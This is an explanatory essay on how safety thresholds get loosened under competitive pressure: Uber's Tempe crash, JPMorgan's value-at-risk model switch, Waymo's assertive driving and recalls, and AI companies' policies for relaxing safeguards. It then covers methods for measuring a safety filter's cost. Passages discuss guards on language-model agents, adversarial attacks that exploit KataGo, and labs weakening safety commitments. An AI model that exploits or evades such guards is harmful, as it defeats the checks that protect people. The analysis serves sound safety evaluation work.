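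Uber had removed other safeguards as well. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber said a new tablet had simplified the second operator's work and that the change let it run more test cars. Both decisions made Uber rely more on the remaining operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone before the crash.

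The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing risk and overseeing its operators. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and rarely checked its videos of operators at work. This is close to Rasmussen's account, in that the defences disappeared one at a time until a single lapse was enough to cause a crash. But the NTSB did not attribute the one-second delay to pressure from competitors.

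After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, tested the effect, and then removed the delay. It reported no increase in false emergency stops, although it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision. Better prediction had removed at least part of the conflict between avoiding false alarms and staying safe, which the delay was meant to manage.

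### JPMorgan's new risk model

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its losses on the portfolio became known as the London Whale affair, after a trader's nickname. Most of the details come from two 2013 reports, one by the bank's own task force and one by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

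In January the portfolio pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and, for four days, the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Just before the higher limit expired, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model. This cut the reported figure for the same positions from $132 million to $66 million, well within the office's limit.

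Part of the improvement came from a formula error. The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the changes looked half as large as they were.

The portfolio tripled in size during the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The new model stopped a warning that would otherwise have gone off every day, though it did not cause the bad trades. Other warnings did go off. According to the Senate report, the office's various risk limits and advisory levels were breached more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Because traders could carry on after a breach, these limits worked more like alarms than filters, and breaches became routine.

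JPMorgan argued that the old model had overstated the risk and that its model reviewers had approved the new one. If the old figure was too high, replacing it would have removed excess conservatism. But the office that asked for the new model needed a lower figure, and the task force found evidence that pressure from the office had made the reviewers hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

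The bank also defended its silence about the switch. In April it reported an average value-at-risk of $67 million for the office without mentioning the new model. In May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* reproduces the argument that Douglas Braunstein, the bank's former finance chief, made to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He argued that the law required no disclosure because the switch was an interim change that the bank had reversed before filing its quarterly report. Whether or not he was right about the law, investors had gone almost a month with a figure about half the corrected one.

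### Waymo's assertive cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a reputation for very timid driving. Its cars waved others through at stop signs, and one passenger spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car whose driver was unloading furniture. Other drivers can push in front of a car that always yields, as in a game of chicken.

Waymo made its cars less passive in 2025. Its product director, Chris Ludwick, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco, where very passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the front of the vehicle, and to cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped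 one for an illegal U-turn.

Waymo argues that some of its cars' earlier caution protected nobody. Ludwick pointed out that road rules can conflict, since a driver must not cross a double yellow line but also must not block the road. Another product director, David Margines, argued that assertive cars are more predictable to the people around them. He said Waymo's data showed that the new behaviour had made its cars safer, though SFist noted that it had not seen the data. If Margines is right, the change removed unnecessary caution. Crossing a double yellow line to get around a parked truck is a plausible example, but a rolling start at a crosswalk looks more like trading safety for performance, because it leaves less time to react if the pedestrian stumbles or turns back.

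A series of safety problems followed. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving round a stopped school bus whose lights were flashing. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the update had worked.

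Most of the incidents the regulator counted happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This suggests that the update did not solve the problem, but it does not show that the update made things worse, because the total is not public and a larger fleet meets more school buses. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

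Waymo also had repeated problems on freeways in 2026. It paused freeway rides in May after a car drove through a construction zone. Its cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

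On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Paoletto that the construction-site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume service (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Its later recall of all 4,488 vehicles handled closed lanes by temporarily keeping the cars off freeways.

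Bindley links the assertive driving to the illegal turns and other bent rules, but neither the regulators' stated reasons nor the reports by Rivers and Paoletto link it to the problems with school buses or closed lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan instead blames software that copes badly with unexpected situations in which people improvise the rules. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) similarly attributes the cars' mistakes to new situations they meet as the company expands.

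Both explanations could be partly true. A car that cannot interpret a police roadblock will do less damage if it waits by default than if it looks for a way round. To test this, Waymo would have to replay the incidents with its older, more cautious software, and it has published no such comparison.

Waymo's strongest defence is its overall record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. With a gap that large, the cars probably remained much safer than the drivers they replaced, even if the assertive driving added some risk.

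But the comparison does not show whether the cars would have been safer still with the old settings. It is also weak evidence about very rare harms. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of human driving would produce only about three deaths. Passing a stopped school bus can hurt a child but usually hurts nobody, so most such violations do not appear in a count of injuries.

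### AI companies and their rivals

Several AI companies have published policies on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these policies also cover when the company may relax its safeguards because of a competitor.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

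Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly says that its safeguards have less value to society if other companies do not adopt them, so Google DeepMind's use of them may depend on what the others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

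All three rely on the argument that a safeguard achieves little once the same danger is available elsewhere. This can be correct, as in the earlier example where open models supplied three-quarters of the help an attacker needed, but its weakness is that every company can use it. If a rule is triggered by what a rival is about to do, two companies could each expect the other to go first and both relax their safeguards, even though neither expectation was true beforehand. This mistake is less likely under OpenAI's condition, which requires an actual release.

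In February 2026 Anthropic went further and replaced its policy. The original 2023 version committed the company not to train more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the firm commitment to stop alone. According to Perrigo's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Time, 2026), Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

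Anthropic defends the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also found that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company may be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old commitment with promises of regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

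This defence changes what the threshold measures. The old policy limited the danger from Anthropic's own models, whereas the new argument concerns how much danger Anthropic adds if others keep developing AI anyway. That added danger may matter more, but outsiders can hardly check it, because it depends on what rivals would have done. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warned in Perrigo's article that without clear thresholds the danger could grow slowly without ever setting off an alarm. The organisations Rasmussen described moved towards accidents in much the same way.

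In July 2026 an outside review found that the leading AI companies, not only Anthropic, had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A weaker commitment makes it easier for a company to loosen a safeguard later, because it no longer has to break its word to do so. It does not prove that the company's models have become more dangerous, since the company may keep the safeguard without promising to.

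### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known formal account of this problem. In its model, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

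Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own, and all choose the same $s$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\delta$, its chance of winning rises by $\delta/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s-s(1-e)=se$, so the cut gains $\delta se/\mu$. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and its AI is now less safe, which costs $\delta/n$. The two balance at

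$$s=\frac{\mu}{ne},$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A wider range of capabilities means more, because skill then decides the race more often than cutting corners does.

If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With a lead of $\Delta$, it can afford a safety level of only $\Delta/e$ before the team in second place would rather undercut it. The average lead among $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$. With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, the average chance of disaster is:

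| Teams | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing who is ahead makes the race more dangerous here, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Reducing enmity helps much more. Two teams that did not know either team's capabilities would take no risk if each valued the other's safe win half as much as its own.

The table's percentages illustrate how incentives work and are not forecasts. The model has one race, one prize, and no customers, courts or regulators. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield reply that companies often have strong reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators intervene. They also argue that companies can cooperate on safety if they trust one another, expect to gain from it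 and have little to lose if a partner cheats.

Events in the robotaxi industry partly support this reply. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. An accident can therefore put a reckless competitor out of the race. But such penalties come only after the harm, and only if the company and its regulators survive it, whereas the disaster Armstrong and colleagues modelled would leave nobody to learn from it.

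*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds, in which teams copy whatever strategy has paid best. If the race can be won quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to win and leave society worse off, so regulation helps. If the race is long, a setback hurts a careless team more, and under some conditions society benefits when teams take more risks. Rules that suit a short race could do harm in a long one, and the competitors may not know which kind they are in.

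### What can hold a threshold in place

One remedy is to let an outsider set the limit. The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways two days after three of its cars entered a closed lane, and the ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The DMV does not lose customers when a Waymo takes longer to arrive, so it has less reason than Waymo to relax the limit.

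An outsider can instead be too cautious, because it gets the blame for a crash but no credit for a faster journey. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, which the overall crash comparison does not show, a long ban there could increase injuries by putting passengers back into cars with human drivers.

Outsiders also depend on the information they receive. Before the Tempe crash, Arizona had no process for assessing the safety of self-driving tests, and federal safety reports were voluntary. The NTSB recommended making these reports compulsory, but it has no power to require this. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a later, failed Arizona bill that would have required companies to report near misses. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so reports of them could alert a regulator to a loosened threshold much sooner.

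Rules that bind every competitor remove the competitive incentive to loosen safety filters. If two evenly matched rivals tighten their filters by the same amount, each still wins half the time. The market access rule for stockbrokers and the minimum distance between aircraft in training dogfights both work this way. In the race model, a minimum safety level that every team had to meet would rule out the worst outcomes.

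Such a rule fails if it leaves out a serious competitor, such as a company in another country, or if nobody can verify compliance. The danger from information in the race model comes from information about the teams' capabilities, not their safety measures, so it is no argument against inspections. A common rule can also protect established companies from new ones that can't afford to comply. A rule that requires one filter design can preserve conservatism that a better design would have removed, so limiting the harm is safer than prescribing the filter.

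The remaining remedy is to require evidence before loosening a threshold. Even after twenty million miles without a serious crash, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as one per just under seven million miles. A few months without a serious crash are therefore too little evidence to justify most loosening. A company can instead run the new setting alongside the old one without acting on its output and examine every case where the two disagree, or relax the threshold in small stages, as Uber did when it removed its one-second delay.

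When a company changes how it measures harm, it should report the old and new figures together for a time. At JPMorgan, reporting both would have shown that the measured risk had halved while the positions stayed the same. The person whose limit is being relaxed should not approve the change. An expiry date also helps, because the owner must argue for the looser setting again rather than keep it until someone objects. JPMorgan's temporary limit had an expiry date, which failed to help only because the office could replace the model before that date.

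## Measuring what a filter costs

Before loosening a threshold, an owner needs to know how much performance the agent would gain and how much more harm it would cause. Switching the filter off and counting wins doesn't show whether the handicap comes from the constraint, conservatism or mismatch, each of which calls for a different response.

### Four combinations of training and running

The basic test trains some agents with the filter and others without it, then runs every agent both ways. Suppose the agents win these shares of their games against the same opponents:

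| | Run without filter | Run with filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without filter** | 60% | 46% |
| **Trained with filter** | 35% | 54% |

Adding the filter to agents that trained without it lowers their performance by 14 points, which is the total handicap. Training with the filter recovers 8 of those points, so about 8 come from the mismatch between training without the filter and running with it. The other 6 come from the constraint and the filter's conservatism together. The bottom row measures how much agents depend on the filter, which matters only if someone might switch it off.

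Studies often leave out one of the four combinations of training and running a policy with or without a filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested navigation policies in 1,000 random environments. A policy trained and run with a filter succeeded 98.8% of the time, the same policy run without the filter 38.7%, and a policy that never had one 51.4%. The study did not test adding a filter to a policy trained without one, which is what many owners do. Wu and colleagues did test this in their touchdown experiment. *CBF-RL* also counted collisions as failed runs, so its success rate combines performance with safety and cannot show how much the filter reduces performance.

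A policy trained with a safety filter can depend heavily on it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that one such policy collided in 98% of episodes without the filter.

The four-way test cannot separate the filter's effect from differences in how well each group learned, so both groups need the same starting positions, tuning and training time. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that some had given only the safe agents easier starting positions, and some had tuned the training settings only for those agents. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

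The filter should also stay frozen. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the filter learned from the policy's data, so removing the filter from the policy's training may have made it worse too.

A filter can help for reasons unrelated to its predictions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guards that predict the consequences of a language-model agent's next action. Safety gains could persist even when they corrupted the predictions, so the agents were not simply acting on accurate predictions. A similar test for a racing car would compare the real filter with a sham one that brakes just as often, but at random moments. If the sham prevented as many crashes, the real filter would be helping only by slowing the car down.

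### Sweeping the threshold

The owner can divide the remaining 6 points by loosening the filter in steps and retraining the agent at each step, because without retraining every new setting adds its own mismatch. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents this way under two risk limits, 0.01 and 0.001, and with no shield.

If loosening a filter improves performance without increasing harm, the performance regained had been lost to conservatism. For example, if the win rate climbs from 54% to 57% with no extra crashes, and the next 3 points come only with more crashes, then conservatism accounted for about 3 points of the loss and the constraint itself for the other 3. The estimate for conservatism could be too low, because a better filter design might recover more than 3 points at the same level of harm, or too high, because the looser setting might already be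 causing crashes that are too rare to show up.

A sweep also needs test cases near the threshold. In *NEXUS* (2026), which filters the plans of language-model agents, the share of unsafe plans caught was the same at every threshold tested. Fixed rules already caught every unsafe plan, and the test set held few plans of medium risk, so the result does not show that changing the threshold is harmless in real use.

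A comparison of two filters should use the whole curve for each, as an experiment with a simulated robot arm shows. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), the arm carried objects past a charged battery, which short-circuits if an object bridges both terminals. One filter intervened when the object came close to both terminals, and the other when it came close to either. With both margins set to 5 mm, the object came dangerously close in 31.2% of episodes under the "both" filter and 8.0% under the "either" filter.

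The "both" and "either" filters offered nearly the same trade-off between safety and task completion once their margins were adjusted, although the "either" filter looks far better before that adjustment. With a 20 mm margin, the "both" filter cut the hazard rate to 1.6%, and the arm completed its task in 42.7% of episodes. The "either" filter reached the same hazard rate with a 10 mm margin, and the arm completed its task in 44.3% of episodes.

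For language models, the results should also include how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) were used. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on digital office work, a guard that could block actions raised GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score from 72.5 to 78.3 and lowered its task completion score from 89.8 to 85.2. On average across the models they tested, runs with this kind of guard used 6.3 times as many tokens as runs without a guard.

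### Choosing the opponents

All these measurements depend on whom the agent plays. A fixed pool of opponents is easy to run and repeatable, and it gives a fair average if it resembles the opponents the agent will meet. The pool should include players that run without a filter and accept crashes, because the two-player theorem's guarantee for a filtered agent does not cover games against them.

Neither kind of opponent is looking for the filtered agent's weaknesses. To find those, the tester freezes the agent and its filter and trains a new opponent to beat the two together. A fixed pool $B$ contains only some of the policies $\Pi$ that an opponent could use, so

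$$V^*-\min_{\pi_2\in B}J(\pi_1,\pi_2)\ \le\ V^*-\min_{\pi_2\in\Pi}J(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The right-hand side is the agent's exploitability. Testing against a pool of opponents gives only a lower bound on it, because adding opponents can reveal a worse result but can't remove one already found.

The bound can be very loose. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. After an attack exposed a flaw, KataGo's developer trained it on positions from that attack, and it never lost to the original attacker again. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used, and the attacker won 92% of its games.

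They also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly every earlier attacker in nearly every game, but a new attacker trained with under 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games against it.

Even a nearly perfect opponent can miss an agent's weakness, because it plays to avoid losing rather than to exploit mistakes. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on a miniature form of poker. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a near-optimal player, while an opponent trained specifically to beat it won 2.23. The best possible opponent would have won an average of 2.39.

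The problem persists with modern training methods. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained opponents won over 90% of games against fighting-game agents, including those from league training, which is designed to make agents robust.

A trained opponent gives only a lower bound, because more training might find a better attack. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a Pokémon benchmark, suggests repeating the training to tighten the bound, and *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reports the best of three independently trained opponents.

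To find out whether the filter caused a weakness, the tester has to train opponents against the unfiltered agent too. Each attack gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, so the difference between the two results can be too high or too low, and both attacks should get the same amount of training. Timbers and colleagues also suggest looking at how much training an attack needs. An agent that loses only to a very clever line of play is stronger than one that always resigns, even if both lose every game to their best opponent.

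### What to record

As in the drone races, the scoring rule can decide which version of an agent is better, so it is best to publish how often each version finished in each position and how often it crashed. Readers can then apply their own rule. They can also divide the gain in wins by the rise in crashes to find the penalty per crash, measured in wins, at which two versions would score equally.

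The *intervention rate* is the share of steps at which the filter changes the agent's action. *LabGuard* (2026) notes that a lower rate is better only when safety is comparable. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the "both" filter had very different results depending on what it did after rejecting a move:

| Response to a rejected move | Steps changed | Hazard rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
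| No filter | – | 26.9% | 44.8% |
| Smallest correction that satisfies the filter | 1.7% | 14.1% | 46.9% |
| Move away from the terminals | 2.0% | 1.6% | 42.7% |
| Stop moving | 20.6% | 3.6% | 14.6% |

The smallest correction and the retreat changed about the same number of steps, but their hazard rates differed by a factor of nine. Small corrections left the object near the limit, where it could easily drift into danger. Stopping probably needed so many interventions because the arm stayed in place and kept attempting the same blocked move. The rate also depends on the threshold, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) advises reporting it with details of the detector and its calibration data.

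The tester should also count near misses, but has to define them before the test. When Cao and colleagues re-scored the same episodes with a hazard distance of 50 mm, the apparent ranking of two filters reversed. Near-miss counts are also an unreliable guide to crashes when the filter changes, because a good filter may let a car race very close to its rival without touching it, producing many near misses and few crashes.

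An evaluation should count harm to others separately, including crashes in which the agent forced a rival off the track without touching it. The count should not rely on the filter, because an agent running without one would then appear to have harmed no one.

### How many games it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ in a win rate near $p$, with a 5% risk of a false positive, a tester needs roughly

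$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

games at each setting. A five-point change from a 50% win rate takes about 1,570 games per setting. The three-point loss to conservatism in the earlier example would take about 4,360.

Playing more games does not reduce the variation between training runs. In the asymmetric touchdown game, the win rate for one of Wu and colleagues' methods had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a five-point difference between two ways of training would take about 98 runs of each, and Wu and colleagues had five. Comparing the same trained agents with the filter on and off avoids much of this variation, so the total handicap is easier to measure than the mismatch.

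Events within one run may also depend on each other. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, notes that each job starts from the state the previous one left, so the run, not the job, is the right unit to count.

Starting both versions from the same positions reduces the number of games needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as enough to detect a difference of 20 points, compared with nearly 100 games per version if the starts are unrelated. Testers can also use a sequential test, which lets them check results as they arrive and stop early. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good produces too many false positives. The sequential test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded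 scores.

Measuring safety takes far more data. If an agent has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate $p$ is the solution to $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which is close to $3/n$. After 300 trials with no failures, the bound is about 1%.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested policies trained to work without a filter and saw no collisions in 1,800 episodes, which gives an upper limit on the collision rate of one in 600 episodes. But those episodes cover six set-ups with three random seeds each. If each seed is a separate training run, only 18 policies were tested, and up to 15% of newly trained policies could still fail the same test.

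Safe rates measured over only a few trials are very uncertain. Wu and colleagues' real robot defended safely in nine of ten trials, which is consistent with a true safe rate anywhere from about 55% to 99.7%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a rate as low as 83.2%, according to *Physical AI*, which recommends exact intervals because the usual approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%.

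As in the robotaxi example, a filter's effect on performance therefore shows up long before its effect on safety. Suppose loosening a filter raises the win rate from 50% to 55% and doubles the crash rate from one race in 1,000 to one in 500. A test with 1,570 races at each setting will probably detect the extra wins. On average, there will be 1.6 crashes at the strict setting and 3.1 at the loose one, but about 31% of the time the loose setting will have no more crashes than the strict one. Detecting the doubling reliably would take about 23,500 races per setting.

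### Estimating rare failures

*Importance sampling* makes rare failures more common in a simulation, then corrects for the change by weighting each failure. If $p(y)$ is the normal probability of a sequence of events $y$ and $q(y)$ is its probability in the altered simulation, each failure counts as $p(y)/q(y)$ of a failure.

For example, suppose a rival swerves in one race out of 1,000, and 5% of swerves cause a crash. In 10,000 ordinary races, a tester would expect an average of 0.5 crashes. If the simulator makes the rival swerve in one race out of ten, the tester sees about 50 crashes. Each counts as $0.001/0.1=0.01$ of a crash, so the estimate is 0.5 crashes in 10,000 races, or one crash in 20,000 races.

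The method fails if the altered simulation misses a cause of crashes. If the car also crashes when its brakes overheat, and the simulator doesn't make overheating more common, the estimate may be precise but far too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that a common method for choosing the altered simulation becomes unstable when failures form several separate groups.

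Another approach, *subset simulation*, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In a simulator, one race in 100 might bring the cars within a metre, one in 100 of those within ten centimetres, and one in 100 of those into contact. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance of contact per race. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this with importance sampling to handle systems that can fail in several ways. But any errors in the simulator, such as wrong tyre grip or unrealistic rivals, carry over into both methods' estimates.

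*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability that a language model produces a rare output. The method alters the model's weights until the output becomes common, then corrects the estimate for the change. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a doubling. Yang and colleagues tested only small models, on events chosen because they could check the true probability.

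An *adversarial search* looks for situations in which the agent fails. It is good at exposing holes in a filter, which engineers can then fix. But as Yang and colleagues point out, finding a failure does not show how often it happens. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also separates searching for individual failures from estimating their probability. In a contest, that probability can change, because a rival who learns about a hole will aim for it.

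An owner may still be able to choose a setting without a good estimate of the crash rate. Suppose an agent has no crashes in 1,570 races at a looser setting and its win rate rises by five percentage points. Its crash rate is then at most about 0.19%, so the looser setting is better if the owner would give up fewer than 26 wins to avoid one crash. The gain in win rate is uncertain by about 3.5 points, and if it is only 1.5 points, the limit falls to 8 wins. These limits may be enough to decide for a simulated drone, but not for a car with a person inside.
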